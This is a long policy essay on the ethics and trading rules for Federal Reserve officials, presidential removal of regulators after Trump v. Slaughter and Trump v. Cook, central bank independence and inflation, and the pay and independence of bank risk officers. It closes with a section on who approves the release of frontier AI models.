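The public learned the background only in November 2025, when the Office of Government Ethics released Kugler's final disclosure form. It listed further trades from 2024 that broke the rules, including purchases of individual shares and trades close to FOMC meetings (Veiga, 2025). Kugler attributed the problems to her husband and said he had not meant to break any rules, according to The Standard's *Former Fed Governor Kugler's exit came amid forbidden trading activity*. Unusually, the Fed's ethics officer had not certified the form. The Office of Government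 Ethics also declined to certify it, and the form included a note stating that her husband had made some of the trades without her knowledge, according to FindKnowDo's *Senate Banking Committee Chair Calls for Fed Ethics Reform*.

Kugler's lack of knowledge matters more for some of the trades than for others. The blackout rule still covers only what an official does "knowingly", though officials are also expected to make every effort to ensure that their spouses comply. The Federal Reserve's ban on buying individual shares applies directly to spouses, so a purchase by Kugler's husband broke it whether or not she knew.

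Refusing the waiver stopped her from getting rid of investments she wasn't supposed to own. Even an official who has broken the policy by buying a banned share must normally give 45 days' notice before selling it, and can't give notice during a blackout. Without these restrictions, the owner of a banned share could sell at once while colleagues with permitted funds had to wait. The disadvantage is that the official keeps a conflict of interest for at least six weeks.

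The Federal Reserve's inspector general had opened an investigation by November 2025. In his report for the six months to March 31, 2026, he listed no substantiated misconduct by a senior official and no closed investigation of a senior official that had gone undisclosed. The case was therefore probably still open then, nearly eight months after Kugler left. Neither her resignation nor the refusal to certify her form is a finding that she personally broke a rule.

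Her departure gave President Trump a vacancy on the Board to fill, as Axios reported in *Key Fed official was under investigation over stock trades, filing shows* (2025). An ethics violation can end a governor's term early and so change who sets interest rates, which is a good reason to have someone independent establish the facts quickly.

### Warsh's sale of more than $100 million

Kevin Warsh sold more than $100 million of assets around the time he became Fed chair in 2026. He did not disclose who bought them, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected.

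When an official sells listed shares, the buyer's identity hardly matters, because the market sets the price and neither side knows the other. It matters much more for a private investment, whose price the two sides negotiate. A buyer who paid 5 percent too much for a $100 million stake would give the official an extra $5 million, and might later want something from the Fed. This is not evidence that anyone overpaid Warsh, but the Federal Reserve's policy does not require officials to name their buyers. The policy is designed to have officials dispose of banned investments within six months, and it includes little about how they do so.

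Officials could give the buyer's name and the basis for the price to an ethics officer in confidence. This would protect the buyer's privacy, but the public would have to trust the Fed's ethics office, and its record before 2022 gives them limited reason to.

A further filing in November 2026 covered transactions by Warsh's wife. Kugler's resignation gives the Fed a reason to check spouses' trades carefully.

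### The directors of the Reserve Banks

Each Reserve Bank also has nine part-time directors, who oversee the bank. Those who don't represent banks help choose its president (Kitco, 2026). The Board in Washington appoints three of the nine, known as Class C directors, to represent the public. These three may not own shares in any bank or in certain other financial companies.

The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes for Selecting Certain Federal Reserve Bank Leaders* (September 2026) found that the Board did not screen candidates' investments before appointing them. The Board keeps a list of more than 3,900 financial institutions that the Fed supervises, but only one of the 12 Reserve Banks routinely showed it to candidates. Candidates had to sell banned shares before taking office, but they signed nothing about their investments until after the Board had appointed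 them.

Directors then certify each year that they own no banned shares. Those with an investment adviser don't have to check their own holdings and may rely on what they have asked or told the adviser, who must also sign a certificate. The Fed had told Bostic that using a manager did not relieve him of responsibility, but two years after the report on his trades, it still let these directors rely largely on their advisers.

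How much this matters depends on what the directors know. They have no direct access to confidential FOMC papers, but Reserve Bank presidents brief them before and after meetings. The Federal Reserve OIG found that one discussion, held the day after an FOMC meeting, covered projected inflation and uncertainty in the world economy, according to its minutes. The OIG thought such a conversation could reveal confidential information.

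The Board's Office of the Secretary only partly agreed. It replied that Fed policy bars presidents and staff from sharing confidential information with directors, and that the conflict-of-interest law, § 208, doesn't depend on what a person knows. The second point is correct, and the Office of Government Ethics has exempted directors from § 208 for several kinds of decision, including monetary policy. But neither point is a reason to excuse directors from reading a brokerage statement once a year.

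The review criticised the Board's procedures but did not accuse any director of trading on secrets. The Board accepted the recommendations and expects to have new certificates ready for approval by mid-2027.

### Whether the Fed would catch a dishonest official

Nearly everything known about breaches since 2022 comes from the officials' own paperwork. Bostic's and Kugler's forms revealed most of the trades, and Bostic reported one of his errors within days. This system is reasonably good at finding mistakes by officials who fill in their forms honestly, but much worse at finding someone who hides a brokerage account. Even a rule requiring brokerage statements depends on officials handing over all of them. Direct feeds from brokers, as in New York, make it harder to alter or omit a trade, but the Fed still has to know that the account exists.

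Both offenders held one of the 19 most senior posts, as a governor or a Reserve Bank president. The Fed or the Office of Government Ethics puts these officials' forms online, where reporters can read them, while breaches by research directors and other staff are less likely to become public. The known cases therefore don't show that senior officials are the most careless. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (July 2026) found that the Board was not actively looking for insiders who might put its information at risk.

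The rules seem to deter some trades. No one has shown that a senior official personally timed a large trade around Fed policy after the rules took effect, whereas several officials made trades in 2020 that at least appeared to be timed that way. The 45-day notice period makes such trades hard to carry out openly. But weak checks would also result in few known cases, so this is only modest evidence of deterrence.

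Deterrence has failed with spouses and money managers, who may not know the rules or may not feel bound by them. Kugler's husband bought individual shares in 2024, even though three officials had already left the Fed in the scandal over the 2020 trades. Harsher penalties would do little to prevent trades that an official doesn't know about. Having brokers block trades that lack pre-clearance would help more, because it would stop forgetful spouses as well as dishonest officials.

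### Who might turn the job down

In 2023 a Board official told the Federal Reserve OIG that strict ethics rules might discourage people from taking part in the FOMC's work and make it harder to keep staff. This was one reason the Fed had applied the strictest rules to so few people. The OIG's evaluation contains no count of candidates lost because of the rules.

Warsh's sales show that at least one very wealthy candidate would accept the rules, but his choice is weak evidence about anyone else. Few jobs in economics have as much influence as chairing the Fed, and members of its Board can defer the tax on a forced sale. A research director at a Reserve Bank has less influence and cannot defer the tax. If the rules are putting people off, they are probably doing so for jobs like that one, and hardly anyone outside the Fed would notice.

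Kugler's case suggests that the restrictions on spouses may be a bigger obstacle than the forced sales. An economist who already keeps their savings in index funds gives up very little by joining the Fed. But a spouse who enjoys picking shares has to stop buying them for as long as the economist holds the job, and a governor's full term is 14 years.

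## Tenure and pay of central bankers and regulatory commissioners

The Constitution gives federal judges life tenure, but only statutes protect central bankers and regulatory commissioners from a president who wants to dismiss them over an unwelcome decision. These statutes usually set fixed, staggered terms and allow removal only for cause. Investment rules don't protect officials from such dismissals.

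Staggered terms limit how many seats one president can fill. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president can count on filling two seats in a four-year term and needs a second term to choose a majority. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) serve five-year terms, one of which ends every year, so a president can fill four of the five seats in a single term. In practice, presidents choose more Federal Reserve governors than the schedule implies because many, like Clarida and Kugler, leave early.

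A fixed term gives an official little security if the president can end it at any time. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court majority described such a term as a ceiling on an official's time in office, not a floor. For-cause protection requires the president to have cause to remove an official before the term ends. Since June 2026, the Federal Reserve has been the only agency whose leaders clearly still have this protection.

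### Roosevelt and the trade commissioner

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Humphrey was a conservative Republican two years into a seven-year term, and Roosevelt wanted someone who supported his economic programme. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

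Roosevelt had reason to expect to win, because in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent and had described his power over executive officials in sweeping terms. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices unanimously ruled against him. They reasoned that the FTC was not really exercising the president's power, because it filled in the details of laws for Congress ("quasi-legislative" work) and decided cases ("quasi-judicial" work). They also thought that someone who held office at the president's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Alexander Hamilton had made a similar argument about judges' salaries.

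Congress used the ruling as a template. Within weeks, the House of Representatives added the same protection to a bill creating a labour relations board, and later that year Congress reaffirmed it for the Federal Reserve's governors. Dozens of other agencies gained the same protection over the following decades.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

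Chief Justice Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can enforce every law alone, so subordinates use that power on the president's behalf. Roberts concluded that a president can answer for subordinates' conduct only if free to dismiss them. He relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, which was setting up the first government departments. On his reading, Congress accepted James Madison's view that the power of dismissal belonged to the president.

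Roberts then considered what the FTC does today. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and files lawsuits on behalf of the United States. He treated all three as executive powers, which entirely undermined the 1935 reasoning.

The same test covers most other regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language about subordinates was "exceptionally broad". Roberts left open whether Congress can still protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, and he did not discuss lower-ranking officials or ordinary civil servants.

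Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that nothing in the Constitution addresses removing officials, and that Congress and successive presidents had worked out how independent each agency should be. She disputed Roberts's account of 1789, noting that in the same year Madison had suggested that an official with partly judicial duties should perhaps not serve at the president's pleasure.

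Sotomayor's practical argument is stronger. Removing one protection weakens the others. The law limits each party to three of the FTC's five seats, but this achieves little if a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans. She also pointed out that presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC, because they choose its chair and can shape its policies through the budget process. Its priorities had changed from one administration to the next even while its members were protected from dismissal.

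### The case for letting presidents dismiss regulators

A commissioner with a secure job can obstruct the programme that voters have just chosen, and voters cannot remove the commissioner. If the president controls the agency, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes and can elect someone else. An official who answers to nobody may be independent, but may also be lazy, captured by an industry or wrong.

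The history of the FTC supports this view, because removal protection in Humphrey's case shielded a partisan rather than a neutral expert. Justice Gorsuch, concurring with Roberts, noted that Humphrey had joined the commission after losing a Senate race. His main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated.

Agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics. Their commissioners depend on Congress for money, so they may just pay more attention to legislators. Kagan, one of the dissenters, made this point in a 2001 article when she was a professor, and Roberts quoted it.

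Excessive caution also harms people, as when a nuclear regulator rejects safe reactors and leaves them with dirtier or more expensive electricity. Even if the regulator's members can be removed, they must still follow the statute, and courts can still overturn a decision that the evidence doesn't support.

This argument is persuasive about policy, such as how quickly to license new reactors or which industries to investigate first, but much less so about whether one reactor's cooling system is safe. Voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and they will rarely hear about such a judgment unless the reactor fails, perhaps decades later. The commissioner, however, knows that the president can fire them tomorrow. Even a small risk of losing office seems to have made elected judges in Washington State impose longer sentences.

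Gorsuch worried instead about the broad powers Congress gave these agencies to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control the agencies. Presidents now do, and a company that has offended the president might face action from several agencies at once. Congress could take the powers back, but the president would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers.

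### *Trump v. Cook*

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's Board in 2022, and her term runs until 2038. On August 20, 2025, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021 she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Within half an hour, Trump demanded her resignation on social media, and five days later he announced that he had dismissed her. No president had tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office while the case continued.

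The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor "for cause" without defining the phrase. The government argued that courts could not review the president's decision, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough cause. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, required a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. If the threshold were low, a president could use almost any past mistake as a pretext for removing a governor. Knowing this, governors might vote differently on interest rates.

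The Court ruled for Cook because Trump had not followed a fair procedure. A governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A post saying that she "must resign, now!!!" did not meet these requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that an exchange of written documents might be enough. The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was sufficient cause for removal. Trump may try again with proper notice, and Cook could then ask a court to decide that question.

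A breach of the Fed's trading rules might well count as cause for removal more easily than a mortgage that predates the job, because the breach is closer to a governor's duties. Strict ethics rules could therefore give a hostile president more grounds to dismiss a governor.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*. Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room* reports that four justices who sided with the president over the FTC in *Slaughter* dissented in *Cook*, while the three *Slaughter* dissenters joined the *Cook* majority.

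Justice Barrett, one of the four, wrote that the rulings are in "serious tension". In *Slaughter*, the Court had said that any agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power and must be under the president's control. The Federal Reserve regulates banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also thought the Court should not have ruled on the Fed's protection, because the government had not challenged it and neither side had submitted arguments about it.

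Roberts justified the exception by comparing the Fed to the two national banks Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. He argued that the founders had deliberately kept monetary policy away from politicians, and that the Fed continues this tradition in a more complicated economy.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the second bank owed its independence mainly to private ownership, not to for-cause protection. Private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, and the president could dismiss the five he appointed. Justice Thomas added that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks.

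Kavanaugh argued, more practically, that doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That is a good reason to want an independent central bank. But one can make a similar argument about consequences for nuclear safety, Sotomayor's first example in her *Slaughter* dissent of work that should be at a distance from party politics.

The Fed's protection is probably more secure than the 5–4 vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional. Barrett, Alito and Gorsuch objected mainly to how much the Court had decided at such an early stage of the case.

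### Nuclear commissioners without job security

The president may dismiss a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same wording that the law uses for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Slaughter* directly covers only the FTC, but the protection for NRC members seems unlikely to survive, because the NRC writes binding safety rules, grants licences and decides disputes about them in its own hearings.

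Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before the ruling. The White House email of June 13, 2025 took effect immediately and gave no reason. Hanson had chaired the commission until that January, and his term ran until June 2029. He objected that the dismissal was illegal. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are rowing in the same direction.

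Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider how it sets radiation limits. Hanson's colleagues almost certainly saw that they might lose their jobs if they disagreed with the president. Still, the timing doesn't prove that Hanson was fired over these orders, and his dismissal alone doesn't show that any safety decision changed.

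The NRC's members now have very strict protection against one kind of personal interest and almost none against another. They may not own a single share in a reactor company. Yet suppose a commissioner earns $200,000 a year, has four years left and could earn $150,000 elsewhere. Dismissal would cost:

4 × ($200,000 − $150,000) = $200,000

A small holding of reactor shares, which the ban prohibits, would put far less at stake. A commissioner who could earn more in industry would lose no money by being dismissed, but would still lose any influence over nuclear safety.

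The president still faces some limits at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to one party, and three must be present for it to act, so a president could not run it with two, which is possible at the Federal Trade Commission. But a president could leave the other party's seats empty and rely on three allies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority for an agency's decisions. If the NRC needed four votes, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. This would slow decisions, or prevent them if the Senate and the president could not agree on appointments.

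A reactor reviewer lower in the organisation still has ordinary civil service protection, at least for now. Gorsuch noted that presidents can move posts into a category without that protection, and that a 2026 rule did this for tens of thousands of jobs across the government.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

The evidence about independent central banks is much better than the evidence about independent safety regulators, because every country has inflation and publishes figures for it. The theory is that elected politicians are tempted to keep interest rates too low, because cheap credit can raise employment before an election while most of the rise in prices comes afterwards. Central bankers who don't fear dismissal can more easily refuse politicians' demands for low rates.

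In the classic study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, scoring each central bank's independence from its government. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no sign that independence was bad for growth or unemployment.

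Low inflation may lead to central bank independence rather than result from it, or something else may cause both. After the hyperinflation of 1923, Germans disliked rising prices unusually strongly. They might have voted for low inflation whatever the central bank's legal status, and they might also have been more willing to make it independent. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry could explain both, since banks lobby against inflation and support independent central banks.

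Laws protecting central bankers don't always protect them in practice. A 1992 study of up to 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank changed was a better guide to inflation. However, the causation may run from inflation to turnover, because governments may dismiss a governor when inflation is already high.

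In Turkey, President Erdoğan removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large interest rate increase. The next governor cut rates while inflation was rising, and official inflation peaked at over 85 percent in October 2022. No other large European economy had inflation close to Turkey's that year, although energy prices were rising everywhere.

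Several kinds of research get around the problem of causation better than a comparison of averages:

- Some economists study reforms within countries. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that making a central bank independent reduced inflation mainly in countries where politicians were under moderate legal constraints. Where constraints were weak, the new law made little difference, presumably because politicians ignored it.
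- Others look at financial markets. In May 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's new government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The inflation rate implied by the prices of government bonds soon fell by roughly half a percentage point. The British public's attitude to inflation can't have changed that quickly, though investors may have been reassured about the new government as well as the Bank.
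- Thomas Drechsel (2024) used records of meetings between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, drawing on President Nixon's well-documented pressure on the Fed's chair before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 7 or 8 percent, with no lasting benefit to the economy.

The methods have different weaknesses, but their results mostly agree. Real independence probably lowers inflation, though by how much is uncertain. It doesn't guarantee low inflation, since American prices rose about 9 percent in the year to June 2022 under an independent Fed.

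These results don't easily apply to a nuclear regulator. The case for an independent central bank depends on politicians being tempted to win votes now with policies that cause problems later. Politicians have a similar reason to prefer quick reactor approvals, but serious accidents are so rare that comparing countries would provide very little evidence.

### What Fed officials earn

Federal Reserve officials receive fixed salaries that don't depend on inflation, employment or how they vote. The chair is at the top level of the government's executive pay scale, which paid $250,600 in 2025, and the other governors are at the next level, which paid $225,700. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is at the same level as an ordinary Fed governor, and the commission's other members are one level lower.

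Federal Reserve governors have no equivalent of the constitutional guarantee for judges' pay, so Congress could cut their salaries. The Fed's budget is more secure because it is funded by the Fed's own income rather than by congressional appropriations.

The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks typically earn between $400,000 and $600,000, more than the governors who supervise them. Each bank's directors set its president's pay with the approval of the Board in Washington. But the presidents have less job security than the governors. Their five-year terms all end at the same time, and the law lets a bank's directors dismiss its officers "at pleasure". The Board can also remove them. A president of the United States with the support of four of the seven governors could therefore influence who holds the other five votes on interest rates, without having to dismiss anyone.

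### Paying a central banker to keep inflation low

Carl Walsh, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) that a government could in theory remove the temptation to inflate by cutting a central banker's pay whenever inflation rose. Such a contract would give the central banker a financial interest in policy outcomes, which a fixed salary is meant to avoid.

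A simple version of the model assumes that the public would like zero inflation and an output slightly above what the economy can sustain. The harm from missing these aims is:

harm = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation in percent, y is how far output is above its normal level, k is how far above normal people would like it to be, and λ is how much they care about output compared with inflation. Output depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected (πᵉ), and on a random shock to the economy, s:

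y = π − πᵉ + s

Suppose the central banker shares the public's aims. Once people have formed their expectations, a little surprise inflation raises output, so the banker keeps adding inflation until the extra harm from prices equals the extra benefit from output:

π = λ(k − y)

But people expect the inflation, so on average output is only normal (y = 0). Average inflation is λ × k, or 2 percent if λ is 0.5 and k is 4, and nobody gains from it.

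Walsh's solution is to set pay by the formula:

pay = salary − t × π

The banker now treats each percentage point of inflation as doing an extra t units of harm, so average inflation falls to λk − t. It falls to zero when t equals λk, which is 2 in the example. If the banker would give up $10,000 to spare the country one unit of harm, the deduction should be $20,000 for each percentage point of inflation.

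The table compares this contract, with a salary of $300,000, to a flat salary and to a strict order to keep inflation at zero. In the bad year, a shock would reduce output by 3 percent if the central bank did nothing.

| Arrangement | Normal year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | Inflation 2%, output normal | Inflation 3%, output 2% below normal |
| Walsh's contract | Inflation 0%, output normal, pay $300,000 | Inflation 1%, output 2% below normal, pay $280,000 |
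| Order to keep inflation at zero | Inflation 0%, output normal | Inflation 0%, output 3% below normal |

The contract reduces inflation by two points in both years without making the recession worse. The strict order also produces zero inflation, but it prevents the banker from easing a recession. Walsh's contract allows this because the banker pays the same $20,000 for each extra point of inflation, and a conscientious banker will pay it when the economy needs help.

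### Why central banks have rarely tried it

No major central bank pays its governor by this formula. One difficulty is that the government must know how much the banker cares about money. If the banker in the example cared twice as much as the government thought, the $20,000 deduction would have twice the intended effect and average inflation would be −2 percent. The banker would then earn a $40,000 bonus for causing prices to fall, which can do serious damage.

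The problem described by the multitask model also applies to central banks, because they are responsible for the safety of the financial system as well as for inflation. At the Fed, 12 people vote on interest rates, so Congress would also have to decide whether to penalise those who voted against a policy that caused inflation.

Bennett McCallum, another economist, argued in 1995 that the contract only moves the problem to the government. A government that wants a boom before an election has no reason to penalize the central banker who delivers one. It could quietly waive the deduction or change the formula. This objection is strong if ministers can rewrite the contract in private, but less so if changing it requires a new law.

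Lars Svensson showed in 1997 that, in this kind of model, giving the central bank a suitably low inflation target has the same effect as Walsh's contract, without any payments. The banker has to take the target seriously, but that is also true of any system that relies on a flat salary.

### New Zealand's agreement with its governor

New Zealand came closest to a contract of this kind. A 1989 law required the finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank to agree on an inflation target and publish it. The first agreement, in 1990, called for inflation between 0 and 2 percent within a few years. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target, and the government could dismiss him if he performed inadequately against it.

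Officials had considered linking the governor's salary to inflation as well. Don Brash, the governor at the time, later explained that they dropped the idea partly because it would look bad if he earned more while people were losing their jobs. But the law included a milder financial incentive. The minister and the governor agreed on the bank's spending in dollars for five years at a time, so unexpected inflation would reduce what the bank could buy.

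In an article published the same year as his proposal, Walsh argued that the threat of dismissal could work much like his formula. Both give the governor something to lose from high inflation, but with dismissal the loss comes all at once rather than in steps of $20,000. New Zealand's government could remove a governor for poor results, whereas in the United States even Trump's lawyers accepted in *Cook* that a president cannot dismiss a Fed governor over a disagreement about policy.

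Inflation in New Zealand often exceeded 10 percent in the 1970s and 1980s but was about 1 percent by the end of 1991. It had started to fall before the law took effect, and it also fell in many countries without such a law, so the agreement was only partly responsible for the decline.

The first real test of the government's threat came in 1995 and 1996, when the bank's preferred measure of inflation rose slightly above 2 percent. Brash kept his job after the bank's outside directors reviewed his performance and did not recommend dismissal. At the end of 1996, a new government agreed with him on a wider target of 0 to 3 percent. Keeping him was probably sensible, since he had missed by a few tenths of a point, but it also supports McCallum's point that a penalty for missing a target depends on the government's willingness to impose it. Since 2019 a committee has set interest rates in New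 Zealand, so the governor is no longer solely responsible for the result.

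## How risk officers are paid at banks and AI developers

Banks are private companies, but regulators have rules about how banks pay the employees who judge risk. A bank's risk staff set limits on lending and trading and can often refuse a deal, while its compliance staff check that it obeys the law. The bank usually makes more money in the short run if these employees say yes.

Suppose a reviewer's bonus is 0.1 percent of the profit of the trading desk she checks. Blocking a trade that would earn the desk $4 million this year costs her $4,000, even if the trade might lose far more five years later.

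### Pay rules for a bank's risk staff

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and three other American bank regulators jointly issued *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*. It advises banks not to base the bonuses of risk and control staff "substantially" on the financial results of the units they review. It recommends basing them mainly on how well these staff do their own work, for example on whether the bank follows its internal controls, and paying staff enough to attract people who can stand up to colleagues seeking larger bonuses.

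The guidance allows risk staff to earn bonuses and own shares. The regulators thought a bonus based on the whole company's profit gives most employees little reason to take risks, because one person's work hardly affects that profit. If the reviewer instead has a $40,000 bonus proportional to her bank's $10 billion profit, blocking the $4 million trade costs her $16. This reasoning doesn't apply to senior executives, whose decisions can affect the whole company's results.

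The regulators also doubted that owning shares makes bankers careful enough. The government insures deposits and lends to banks in trouble, so shareholders don't bear all the losses from a failure and may accept more risk than is good for everyone else.

European rules are stricter. *Prudential Supervision*, part of the EU's 2013 banking directive, requires banks to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies* (2021) add that this pay should be mainly fixed. Banks should set any bonus separately from the results of business decisions the control staff took part in, such as approving a new product. Approving a product is probably banking's closest equivalent to approving the release of an AI model.

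Pay that is "mainly fixed" can still include a sizeable bonus. A risk officer with a salary of €200,000 and a bonus of €60,000 gets 77 percent of the total as fixed pay. EU law generally requires senior risk staff to take at least half of a large bonus in shares or similar instruments, and to wait several years for much of it. Lawmakers wanted bankers to lose money if their decisions later went wrong. Under this rule, the officer would receive €30,000 of the bank's shares, whereas the NRC would make a senior reactor reviewer sell even one share in an applicant.

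In the United States, Congress ordered six agencies to write joint rules or guidelines on incentive pay by April 2011. They hadn't finished by March 2026, according to the updated version of *Bank Regulation* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Agency leaders disagree about whether to set general principles or specific limits. The 2010 guidance appears to remain in use, since PolicyRisk's *OCC Renews Guidance Collection on Fair Bank Incentive Compensation Policies* (2026) reports that one regulator was renewing the related paperwork requirements in February.

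### Who can dismiss a chief risk officer

Rules about bonuses don't help a risk officer whose boss can fire them for refusing a deal, so regulators also make rules about who oversees the officer. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), bank holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets must have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee's chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years. The officer's pay must be consistent with "an objective assessment" of the company's risks, but the rule doesn't cap bonuses or restrict shares.

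The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has more detailed standards. Under the OCC (2016) version, the board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of any chief risk executive. No executive in charge of a business line may oversee the risk unit. Risk staff must also tell the board or its risk committee when their assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, which makes it harder for a chief executive to remove a critic quietly.

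The EU has similar protections. The pay committee of a bank's board directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, and the bank can't remove its head of risk without approval from the board in its supervisory role.

These rules do not give chief risk officers tenure. A board can replace one without finding neglect or misconduct, whereas a president needs cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor. The board also answers to shareholders, who profit from risks that pay off. The rules mainly protect risk officers from the executives whose decisions they review.

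Paul Moore's case illustrates why that protection matters. Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008. He told Parliament in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned that the bank was growing too fast, and had replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason for his dismissal, and an inquiry it commissioned from the accountants KPMG supported the bank.

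The American protections may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (December 2025)* (2025).

### Whether risk officers change what banks do

The most convincing evidence comes from Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), which studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Sales staff could approve safer-looking loans themselves, but loans that scored as riskier also needed approval from the risk department. Berg compared loans just above and just below the cut-off score, which should have been almost equally risky, and used a change in the cut-off as a second test. Involving the risk department reduced defaults by more than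 half.

This is good evidence that a second reviewer with no sales role improves decisions, but it is less informative about rare disasters. A bank makes thousands of mortgage loans and soon learns which borrowers stop paying, whereas the chief risk officer's most important judgments may concern a crisis that happens once in a career.

For those judgments, researchers have had to compare whole banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in a 2012 study that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

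Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so these comparisons probably overstate the effect of the post itself. They also provide little support for flat pay. Ellul and Yerramilli give a bank a higher score when its chief risk officer's total pay is closer to the chief executive's, which they treat as a sign of status within the bank. Their results are better evidence that a risk officer needs authority.

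Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while the risks that led to its failure in 2023 were growing. The GAO found that a median of 86 percent of executive pay at three banks that failed in 2023 depended on performance, compared with 83 percent at similar banks. All the pay packages had features meant to discourage excessive risk. The difference in performance pay is too small to explain much about why the three banks failed and the others didn't.

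### Who approves a new AI model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves, within the law, whether a new model is safe enough to release. They and nine other companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

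The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 percent each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto at most of the companies. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may have a capable risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention.

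Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The officer must also tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders. Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

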